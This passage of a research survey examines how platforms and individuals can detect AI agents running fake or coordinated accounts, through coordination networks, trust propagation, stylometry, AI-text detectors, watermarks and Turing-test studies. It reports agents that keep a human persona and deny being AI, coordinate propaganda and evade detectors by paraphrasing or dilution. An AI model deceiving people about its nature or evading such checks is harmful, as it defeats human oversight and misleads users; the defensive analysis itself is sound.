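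More activity also makes a classifier more accurate. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model behind an agent, their classifier's average F1 score was 0.27 after ten events on the page, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An event can be as small as a click or key press, so a short visit may produce many.

Page interaction is therefore the most promising of these signals for an account that posts only once or twice. Wang and colleagues found that their classifier stopped improving after about three minutes of activity, or one minute if it also used browser settings. Registering an account, filling in a profile and writing a comment could easily take that long. This would work only if the platform collected the data from the first visit and the agent used the ordinary page.

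A long deception can be just as hard to detect if most of it happens outside the platform where it began. An agent running a romance-baiting scam may send hundreds of messages over several weeks, plenty for a timing analysis, but that platform cannot analyse messages sent through another app. The victim can see when replies arrive, but an instant answer at three in the morning is weak evidence of automation if the sender claims to live in another time zone.

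## Finding accounts that act together

Investigators of mass campaigns look for accounts that behave unexpectedly alike. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so these accounts may have the same operator. An account can post at a human pace and go quiet at night, for example, but still share the same obscure links as 40 others.

### Building a coordination network

A coordination network is a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described what has become the standard way to build one:

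1. Choose a trace that the suspected operation would leave, such as links, reposts, images or posting times.
2. List which accounts left each trace, and drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Inspect the clusters that remain.

Suppose that an analyst has recorded which links 1,000 accounts shared. A common choice of weight is:

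weight of a link = ln(number of accounts ÷ number that shared the link)

A news story that 500 accounts shared has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. An obscure page that four accounts shared has a weight of ln 250, or 5.52. Each account has a list of weights, with a zero for every link it did not share. To find the cosine similarity of two accounts, the analyst multiplies their lists link by link, adds up the products and divides the total by the length of each list. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The similarity is 0 for accounts with no links in common and 1 for accounts that shared the same links.

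| What the two accounts shared | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| The news story and the same obscure page | 1 | 1 |
| The news story, and a different obscure page each | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The last figure is (ln 2)² ÷ ((ln 2)² + (ln 250)²). Without weights, the second pair would have a similarity of 0.5 because both accounts shared a story that half of all the accounts had shared.

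Weighting does not help with accounts that have done very little. Two accounts that have each shared only the news story also have a similarity of 1, because their lists contain nothing else to tell them apart. Pacheco and colleagues therefore required each account to have at least five tweets with images, eight tweets or ten retweets, depending on the case.

In three of their five case studies, they then kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of the links between accounts. A percentage cut-off always keeps some links, even if nobody is coordinating, so someone has to look at what the accounts in each cluster posted.

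The method can find groups that a bot detector would miss. Pacheco and colleagues ran bot detectors on the accounts from three of their case studies, and in two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. In one case study, which used Twitter handles as the trace, they found 23 accounts that had taken the same handle within five days, possibly to keep a persona active after users had reported it.

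Another study searched tweets from around the time of the 2018 American midterm elections for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. On one day, the largest group had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through an app for protesting to President Trump about gun deaths. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but people who supported the cause could have signed up for the app under their own names. A news site's share button can also lead strangers to post identical text.

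### Combining several traces

A network built from a single trace can miss much of a campaign. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) measured how much in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*. They studied 49 million tweets that Twitter had published from 9,663 accounts it had suspended for taking part in influence operations. For comparison, they used about 159,000 other accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

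They built five networks, each from a different trace, and a fused network that linked two accounts if any of the five linked them. The table gives the percentage of each country's operators that appeared in each of the six networks.

| Origin | Same retweets | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Fast retweets of the same users | Similar text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 12% | 32% | 84% |
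| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 71% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 11% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 22% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 61% | 77% | 96% |

An analyst who looked only for shared links would have placed nearly all the Russian accounts in the network, but fewer than half of the Cuban ones.

Genuine users appear in these networks too, so the next step is to separate them from the operators. The usual approach keeps only the most similar pairs of accounts. With cut-offs from earlier studies, its average AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61 depending on the trace, which is close to guessing. The researchers got better results by scoring each account's centrality, which is high when an account resembles many others that are themselves well connected. An operator's account may resemble hundreds of others,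 but each only slightly. In the fused network, centrality had an average AUC of 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts from that network reached an average precision of 96%. When the researchers pooled all the countries, precision was 95% and recall was 70%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The operators' accounts had about 5,100 tweets each on average, while the comparison accounts had about 80, so the operators had far more chances to match someone. Twitter also never fully explained how it had found the operators, so the researchers' method may partly have reproduced Twitter's own. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that classifiers tested on similar networks did worse on campaigns that were not in their training data and on legitimate communities.

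### Spreading trust through friendships

Friendships provide evidence that does not depend on what accounts post. The program SybilRank uses friendships to rank accounts by how likely they are to be fabricated. (Computer scientists call multiple identities run by one operator Sybils.) Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for networks where both sides must agree to a friendship (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, 2012).

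SybilRank starts from a few accounts that staff have checked and believe to be real, and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends:

new trust of an account = sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

The program stops after a small number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts gain no advantage. Staff inspect the accounts with the lowest scores.

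Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five real accounts and four fabricated ones, with only one friendship connecting the two groups. Two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend and the fabricated ones have between 5 and 18. After more than 50 rounds, every account would have about 27 units per friend. Stopping early works because little trust has yet crossed the friendship between the groups.

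The method therefore assumes that fabricated accounts make few friends among real users. This held for many accounts on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with 11 million users. When staff inspected samples of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% were fabricated, compared with only about 5% of the accounts they inspected because of user reports. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fabricated accounts fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%, because those with many real friends ranked higher. Cao and colleagues could not publish how many such accounts the method had missed.

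The assumption failed on Renren, then China's largest social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fabricated accounts there and found that more than 70% had no fabricated friends. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with about 135,000 friendships inside the group and 9.8 million with real users. That is about 155 real friends per fabricated account, and plenty of trust would reach the group through those friendships. The results may have differed from Tuenti's partly because Tuenti was open by invitation only, so every fabricated account began with a link to whoever had invited it.

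Renren users accepted 26% of the friend requests from a sample of fabricated accounts, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. Yang and colleagues built a detector that used the share of an account's requests that were accepted, how often it sent them and whether its friends knew one another. Renren used the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

An AI agent could weaken both methods by getting to know people before it sends them friend requests. Gressel and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent kept up text conversations for a week, suggests this is feasible. Because this would take time for each target, SybilRank should still work better against thousands of accounts made with little effort than against one carefully cultivated by an agent. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have few friends whether or not they are genuine. *Friend or Faux* (2020)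 notes that tests of these methods often left out users who had joined in the previous one to six months, which gives a new fabricated account time to do harm.

Open-source projects usually have no friendship network to analyse. A project could instead use records of which contributors have had code accepted, but the agent behind Kai Gritun had several pull requests accepted within two weeks.

### Pairs that support each other

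When there are only two accounts to examine, investigators can look at how the accounts interact. Kumar and colleagues compared the sockpuppet pairs they had found in comment sections with pairs of ordinary users. On average, the sockpuppet pairs had posted together in 6.57 threads, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary pairs, and had voted on each other's posts 9.35 times, compared with 0.40.

The first difference is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers identified sockpuppets by their repeated appearance in the same discussions. The second may largely follow from the first, since accounts that appear together 20 times as often have more opportunities to vote on each other's posts. The direction of the votes is more informative. The less active account in a pair voted on the main account's posts 14.2 times on average, compared with only 4.5 votes in the other direction.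 Some operators were apparently using the less active account to make the main one look popular.

Open agreement was less common, with one account supporting the other's arguments in about 30% of pairs. In 10%, one account argued against the other, sometimes so badly that it may have been trying to discredit the opposing side. The remaining 60% were neutral, so a detector that looks only for agreement would miss most pairs.

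Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on activity, writing and other users' reactions. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.68 for telling sockpuppets from ordinary users when given a single account, and 0.91 for picking a known sockpuppet's partner from two candidates. A real site has thousands of candidates, which makes the task much harder. Still, the result suggests that when a moderator has caught one account in a lie or found malware in its code, it makes sense to look next at the accounts that defended it.

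### Whether AI agents still match one another

Language models can express the same point in many ways. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues describe a swarm as a group of agents that keep their identities and memories and work towards shared goals with little supervision. The agents vary their tone and content and adapt to people's responses. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could evade detectors that look for copied text or synchronised posting, because each agent can have its own slang and rhythm. *TeleTwin* (2026) makes a similar point about spam campaigns, which can easily use language models to avoid pushing identical content into a trending topic.

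In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues thought that operators might use GPT-2, an early language model, to reword their messages. They chose shared hashtags as a sign of coordination because the accounts would still need to reach the same audience. The same reasoning applies to other choices that follow from the operator's goal. Agents can easily disguise their wording, but a campaign for a candidate still has to promote that candidate, and sockpuppets meant to get a pull request approved still have to support it. Investigators may therefore be able to connect accounts by whom they target and whom they help, even when their wording differs.

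In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in a simulated social network. They ran the simulation ten times in each of three settings, with 50 agents and 50 rounds per run. Some agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the rest played ordinary users. In the first setting, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met in private every five rounds to propose strategies, which another agent combined into a plan.

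When campaign agents knew only their goal, 83% of their reposts were of posts by other campaign agents. This rose to 96% when they knew who their teammates were and was 95% when they also planned together. The table shows other traces they left, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trace | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they chose to repost | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
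| Similarity in meaning of their own posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Share of possible connections within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Share of those connections that went both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate almost as strongly when they only know who their teammates are as when they plan together. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) presents this as coordination without human direction. But the prompt that named the teammates also told the agents that they "must actively coordinate" and that coordination was "not optional". The agents may therefore have increased their mutual support mainly because they were told to.

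The goal-only setting is better evidence that a shared goal leaves traces. Those agents had no list of teammates and were not told to work together, yet their reposts overlapped more than twice as much as those of ordinary agents. However, only campaign agents knew the hashtag at first, so they could infer that any early post using it probably came from a teammate. Their posts were also similar in meaning, which suggests that agents with the same model and goal do not produce the variety that Schroeder and colleagues fear unless an operator arranges it.

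The overlap in reposts also persisted in a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign. It was 0.28 in the goal-only setting and 0.40 when the agents planned together. Direct connections within the group became much sparser, with less than 5% of possible connections present in any setting. On a large platform, then, looking for accounts that boost the same third parties may work better than looking for accounts that talk to each other.

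The main results come from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and none of these agents had a reason to hide, because the simulated network had no moderators and suspended nobody. A real operator could have agents support different allies or hide the campaign among unrelated activity. If two accounts both post one rare link, and each also posts nine equally rare links that the other doesn't, their cosine similarity is only 0.1. An analyst can counter this dilution by comparing only what accounts do on the disputed topic, but has to know the topic first.

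Schroeder and colleagues still recommend monitoring platforms continuously for unusual coordination and testing detectors against simulated swarms. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate the statistics of a real grassroots movement, whose members also share targets and allies. Shared support is therefore weak evidence of coordination when the cause is popular, since thousands of strangers may back a well-known candidate. It is stronger evidence when few strangers have any reason to back the cause, such as an obscure change to a network-scanning program.

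### Two or three accounts pressing one maintainer

A small group that pressures one person will usually fall below the detection thresholds. The account that vouched for the malicious code in the AISI incident joined too few discussions for Kumar and colleagues' rule, and Pacheco and colleagues' case studies required several posts from each account. Centrality would also miss such a group, because two accounts that resemble only each other score low in a network that contains larger groups.

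Lowering the thresholds for a whole platform would not solve the problem, because any two new accounts whose only action was to comment on the same page would have a similarity of 1. A large platform has many such pairs.

Small groups are easier to find when accounts are matched on more detailed behavior. Using hashtag sequences, Pacheco and colleagues found groups as small as two accounts, including a pair that advertised an online casino. Platforms can also use private information about how accounts are related. Google's *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* describes a system that led to the removal of 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months, an average of fewer than three channels per cluster. But those channels were mass-producing synthetic spam, which gave the system much more evidence than a few comments would.

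A maintainer has neither that information nor a long record of activity to compare, but she does know which decision people are trying to influence. She could therefore look more closely whenever at least two accounts with little or no history take the same side on one disputed request, even if they use different words and post at different times.

To estimate roughly how often this would happen by chance, suppose that 2% of the people who comment on a project's pull requests have new accounts with no other activity. If two people independently support a disputed request, the probability that both are such newcomers is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. A project with 500 disputed requests a year, each with two supporters, would see such a coincidence about once every five years.

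False alarms would be more frequent in practice, because honest newcomers often arrive together. A company may ask several employees to support a fix it needs, or a post on another site may send annoyed users to the same page. The maintainer should therefore not treat the pattern as proof of sockpuppets. She can give the newcomers' endorsements no weight and ask someone she already knows to review the code. If the newcomers are honest, they only have to wait a little longer for the fix.

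The rule should apply to the supporters even if the person they are helping has a long record. Jia Tan already had a record of useful patches when the apparent supporters, who had almost no history, began pressing the XZ Utils maintainer. The disputed request was for a new maintainer, so a rule covering only pull requests would have missed it.

According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), analyses of whole campaigns are often retrospective and difficult to use in real time. A maintainer can check the supporters' histories before she approves anything, but a platform-wide analysis may find the group only after users have installed the new version.

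An operator can get past the rule by using accounts that already have a history, either bought or built up by an agent over several months. The rule also doesn't detect a single account arguing on its own.

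## Comparing writing style and testing for AI-written text

Even when an account works alone, investigators can examine its writing. They can ask whether the same author also writes for another account, and whether the text was written by a machine. These are separate questions, because one person can write for several sockpuppets without AI, and strangers can use the same chatbot.

### How stylometry works

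Stylometry identifies an author from measurable writing habits. Traditional methods count features that writers rarely think about, such as punctuation, sentence structure, function words ("the", "of", "but") and short sequences of characters. Counting "n't", for example, shows how often someone uses contractions, whatever the topic. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) adds measures such as average word length and the share of words that a writer uses only once, and gives the results to a language model to help it compare two texts.

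Newer methods use a neural network to find an author's writing habits. The network turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses three texts at a time, two by one author and one by someone else, and adjusts the network so that the embeddings of the first two end up closer together. The network can learn habits that nobody thought to count, but it can also learn the author's favourite subjects and treat them as style.

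*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of style comparison on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 ordinary writers. Neural networks correctly judged whether two texts had the same author about 88% to 91% of the time. Naming the author from 50 to 150 candidates was harder, and a classifier that used hand-picked features was right for 34% to 46% of texts. The texts averaged roughly 300 to 600 words, much longer than a sockpuppet's comment endorsing a pull request needs to be.

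### Matching sockpuppets on Wikipedia

When Wikipedia editors suspect someone of using sockpuppets, they present their evidence to an administrator, who may also check technical logs. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025) tested whether writing style could help. The researchers collected 23,610 past investigations and used the short messages in which editors describe their changes. For each case, they trained a model on the messages of the most active sockpuppet. They then tested whether it could distinguish the messages of the operator's other accounts from those of honest editors who had worked on the same articles in the same period. Earlier studies had trained on a mixture of an operator's accounts, which showed the model in advance how the operator's style varied.

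A few dozen messages are too few to train a model well from scratch, so Raszewski and De Kock first trained their model on about 12,200 investigations to find a starting point from which it could adapt quickly to a new operator. On 1,355 other investigations, this raised the average AUC from 0.68 to 0.79 and precision from 60% to 69%, with recall of about 71%. They also trained one model on all the training investigations together, as if sockpuppets had a common style, but its AUC was only 0.63.

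About a third of the test messages came from sockpuppets, so precision would be lower on an ordinary page. The model's input also included the title of each edited article, so it may have learned partly what an operator edited. It did badly when operators left the message blank or just named the section they had changed, as many honest editors do. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that it cannot replace human investigators. They also warn that it could expose people who keep a second account to stay safe while editing politically contentious articles. They did not test it on AI-written messages.

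### Recognising a troll campaign by its content

A campaign's posts can resemble one another even if many people write them. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) looked for such similarities in Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan troll activity aimed at the United States. Their classifiers used features such as a post's timing, its word count and how it related to other material from the same period. They trained and tested them month by month on Twitter data and, for Russia, also on Reddit data.

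The classifiers could usually follow a campaign into the next month and recognise its messages from other accounts. Venezuelan activity was the easiest to track and Russian activity the hardest. Performance fell as the researchers tried to predict further ahead. They warned that the method works only if someone has already identified recent activity by the campaign, and that the features that distinguish a campaign change over time (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs [SPIA], 2020).

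Some of these features should remain when AI agents write the posts, because the operator still wants every account to push the same subjects. An agent that invents a persona to deceive one person is much harder to find this way, because there may be no earlier campaign for a detector to learn from.

### When a model writes for every persona

An operator can ask a language model to give each persona its own style. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini each have a recognisable default style, as individual people do, but models can also play characters who write very differently. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) suggests that some habits from training may persist regardless of the prompt.

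Even persistent writing habits would identify only the model, which millions of people may use. Two honest strangers who polish their posts with ChatGPT could look like one author. An operator could also look like several people by using a different model for each account. An investigator who finds two accounts with the same AI-like style therefore needs other evidence that one operator runs both.

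Impersonation is easier to test for, because the real person has usually left some writing to compare against. Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave six models five samples of an author's work and a summary of another text by the same author, and had them write that text in the author's style. Their verification networks accepted about 95% or more of the imitated news articles and emails as the author's own, along with between 50% and 66% of the forum posts and about 20% of the blog posts.

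The models were less skilful at imitating formal writing than these figures suggest. Four of them also wrote from the summary alone, without seeing any of the author's work, and the networks still accepted about 93% of their news articles and 85% of their emails. The networks were evidently responding to the subject as well as the style. Informal writing seems more useful for detecting an impersonator, although the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones may imitate it better.

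### How AI-text detectors work

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and choosing among the likelier ones. Some detectors run a text through a model and measure how predictable its words are:

score = (1 ÷ number of words) × sum of log(probability of each word, given the words before it)

A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. DetectGPT refines this idea by making small changes to the text and checking whether they make it less probable, as they tend to when a model generated the original. Such methods work best with the model that produced the text, but investigators seldom have access to it. Binoculars avoids the need for that model by comparing the predictions of two openly available models.

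Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. They can use any difference between the two, including differences that exist only in the training data.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer builds into a model's output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which each word determines, by a secret rule, a "green" list of words for the next position, and the model picks words from that list more often than it otherwise would. The detector counts the green words. If half of all words would be green by chance, an ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of 7, so 150 would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word comment, the same proportion is 15 green words, and about one ordinary comment in 50 would have at least that many by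 chance.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested a watermark detector on news passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). At a false positive rate of 1%, it recognised 99.3% of the watermarked passages, but only 9.7% after another model had paraphrased them repeatedly. The researchers also showed that an attacker could learn the watermark's pattern and write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the watermarked model. A watermark detector also can't identify an agent whose operator chose a model without a watermark.

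### Short posts and edited posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on posts of the kind an influence campaign might use. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, all written before March 2022, and generated 505,159 AI posts. The models wrote some of these posts by rewording a human tweet and others from only a topic and a point of view. The researchers also fine-tuned some models (trained them further) on up to 2,000 unrelated human tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

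The table shows the accuracy of two detectors on posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Humans wrote half the posts in each test, so guessing would give 50%.

| How GPT-4o produced the posts | GPTZero, a commercial detector | Classifier trained on the same kind of posts |
|---|---|---|
| From a topic and point of view | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| By rewording a human tweet once | 68.7% | 90.0% |
| From a topic and point of view, after fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets | 49.4% | 71.6% |

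Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were recognizable by their length and many emojis. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences, and human readers then also did little better than chance. The classifier's results also overstate how well it would work in practice, because an investigator would not normally have labelled posts from the operator's private model. Training on output from even a closely related model reduced accuracy. A classifier trained on one fine-tuned version of a small Llama model detected that version with 86% accuracy, but accuracy was only 78% when the classifier was trained on another version, which had been fine-tuned on more tweets from the same collection.

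The figures for reworded tweets are the most relevant to honest users who have a chatbot improve their own posts. Whether such a post counts as AI-written depends partly on the definition, since the model only reworded a person's opinion. Detecting AI wording does not show whose opinion the post expresses.

Detectors can also mistake human-written posts for AI-written ones. Yang and Menczer scored accounts by averaging the results of OpenAI's text classifier over their tweets. At the best cut-off, this separated the fox8 bots from the human accounts in their benchmark with an F1 score of 0.84. But the same cut-off labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts (41%) as bots. When they examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Some had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" or "amen" alone was enough to exceed the cut-off. OpenAI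 later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

For each real Reddit or Telegram message in the training data that Trokhymovych and colleagues used, a model wrote an imitation of about the same length for the same point in the discussion. The model was given a description of the user based on earlier conversations and, in half of the conditions, five similar discussions that the user had joined. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages in 17 languages. Because both messages in a pair belong to the same discussion, a classifier cannot easily succeed by learning which topics AI writes about.

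Their best classifiers had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those of more than 150. The strongest one's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.953 when the imitating models had seen similar discussions by the user, and was only 0.73 for Chinese. These results are for messages like those in the training data, and the classifiers did much worse on single posts by the fox8 bots. One reason may be that the real messages contained far more links than the imitations, so a classifier could have learned to treat a link as a sign of a human author.

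### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the highest AUROC any detector can achieve is limited by how much human and AI writing differ. AUROC, also called AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI writing differs from human writing. If all possible texts were sorted into an "AI" pile and a "human" pile in the way that best separates the two, TV would be the share of AI texts that land in the AI pile minus the share of human texts that land there. TV is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text.

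A detector also sorts texts into two piles, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by no more than TV:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Recall also cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that satisfies both conditions gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At that TV, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV can shrink as models get better at imitating people, which would lower the ceiling towards 0.5, the result of guessing.

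Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator can often collect many posts from one account. Small differences add up, so detection remains possible in principle unless the model writes exactly as people do. For *n* independent posts, the largest possible TV is:

TV for *n* posts ≤ 1 − (1 − TV for one post)ⁿ

If each post has a TV of 0.2, ten posts together could have a TV of up to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. At that maximum, the ceiling on AUROC rises to about 0.99.

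Even the best possible detector may fall well short of these upper limits. Suppose AI and human posts differ only in that 60% of AI posts contain an emoji and 40% of human posts do. TV is then 0.2, and the best possible detector counts the posts with emojis. Its AUROC is 0.60 for one post and about 0.81 for ten. Nobody knows the TV between human and AI writing on a real platform, and it will differ between models, prompts and groups of people.

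The calculation for ten posts also assumes that the posts are independent, which is doubtful. An agent writes all of a persona's posts with the same model and often with the same instructions. If it imitates a person well in the first post, it probably does so in the next nine, so each further post adds less evidence than an independent one would. An honest user whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's will likewise look suspicious in every post, and averaging her scores will make a false accusation look more certain.

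Even if posts are independent, the argument does not help detect an account that posts only once. An account whose owner writes most of the posts and lets an agent write a few may also escape detection, because averaging across all the posts dilutes the effect of the agent's.

### What careless operators left behind

Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets in which the fox8 bots accidentally revealed that an AI model was writing. In 81% of them, ChatGPT appeared to be refusing to write something harmful or hateful. In another 12%, it was explaining that it could not do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter. The accounts also used stolen selfies. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT's release, caught almost none of the bots.

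These tweets are not a representative sample of what the botnet wrote, because harmful requests are more likely to produce a refusal. Searching for such messages is also unlikely to work for long. Yang and Menczer pointed out that an operator could block the messages with a simple keyword filter.

In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that sells tools for finding influence campaigns, identified at least 400 accounts on X that mainly promoted members of the second Trump administration. The accounts posted only replies. Their wording varied, which made them harder to match than accounts that paste identical text, but they kept repeating the same ideas and adjectives. Posts about the press secretary Karoline Leavitt, for example, repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent".

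At least one account posted what looked like a model's error message. Alethea got exactly the same words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving it a prompt that might break its rules, which is reasonable evidence that the operator used Gemini for some posts. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from. The output attributed it to a Google model, but this adds little evidence because a chatbot has no record of what it wrote for other users.

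Other posts used the hashtag #Trump2021 or misspelled Leavitt's first name, but people do that too. Contradictions between posts are more revealing. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients, some accounts in one cluster defended the decision and others attacked it. One account praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow and later accused her of spreading propaganda. Alethea thinks the model was matching the mood of the wider discussion instead of following a script. The operator might also have changed the instructions or wanted to appear on both sides.

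Creation dates, profile pictures and posting times were stronger evidence than writing style that the accounts belonged together. The operator had created most of them in batches on the same dates, and some had the same profile picture. They posted mainly on weekdays, between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time. Alethea did not establish who ran them. X suspended at least 70 of them during the investigation.

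An agent that reviews its own posts could avoid leaked error messages and obvious contradictions, so their absence is weak evidence that an account is genuine. They are still worth searching for, because the search takes little effort and some operators will remain careless.

### Why AI-written text is weak evidence of deception

Suppose that one account in 1,000 is deceptive, and that 90% of deceptive accounts and 30% of honest ones use AI to write. For every 1,000 accounts, a detector that identified AI text without error would flag an average of 0.9 deceptive accounts and about 300 honest ones, so only 0.3% of the flagged accounts would be deceptive.

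Real detectors also mistake human writing for AI text. Dawkins and colleagues warn, citing research from 2023, that they may do this more often for some demographic groups and for people with different language skills. A plausible reason is that someone writing in a second language may stick to common words and familiar phrases, which a detector based on predictability treats as signs of AI. That person also has good reason to ask a chatbot for help with her English, so she may attract suspicion whether or not she uses one.

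Dawkins and colleagues recommend starting from a particular harm, such as a campaign that fakes public support, and treating AI-written text as one piece of evidence about it. Signs of AI writing are more useful when they contradict something the account has claimed. If a contributor insists that he writes every message without AI, a watermark in several long messages is a good reason to question him. A chatbot's refusal posted by accident can reveal more than writing style, because it may show what the operator asked for. Someone who only wants her English corrected has no reason to ask a chatbot for abusive replies to strangers, although she might post a refusal as a joke.

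## Checking the identity of someone who contacts you

A recipient can't see the sender's login records and often has only a few messages to read. But the recipient can question the sender, look for them elsewhere and refuse their requests. Questioning works less well than most people would expect.

### How well people can tell

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, asked 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants to tell people from AI. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two partners side by side, one human and one AI. Both tried to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator decided which one was. Jones and Bergen told some models little more than to seem human, and told others to also play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They later ran a 15-minute version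 with 205 new participants.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI partner | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | Not tested |
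| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | Not tested |

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona correctly identified the human only 27% of the time. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, so they must have noticed differences between the human and the AI and misread them. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

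People who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but they still judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human 69% of the time.

Most interrogators made small talk. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models' training data includes so much about both. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either approach, and those who did may already have been better at telling humans from AI.

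Asking directly whether an account is run by an AI is no more reliable. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models the persona instructions from their week-long texting experiment, then asked each model five versions of "Are you an AI?" 20 times each. All 300 answers maintained the human persona. One volunteer in the experiment had asked her partner whether he was using AI to reply, and believed the agent when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and that explanation was also accepted. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. They had noticed oddities but explained them away while they believed that both partners were human.

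People have done better in some other studies. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players judged whether their partner was a person or a bot after a two-minute chat. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. The paper's own experiment put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats, four to a room, and participants sometimes took a model for a human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, people were right 73% of the time overall and 84% when one speaker was a machine.

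Those listeners also misjudged 30% of the conversations between two humans. If one caller in 100 were a machine, a person with the same error rates would be right less than 3% of the time when she suspected one, and if she acted on every suspicion, she would mostly offend real people.

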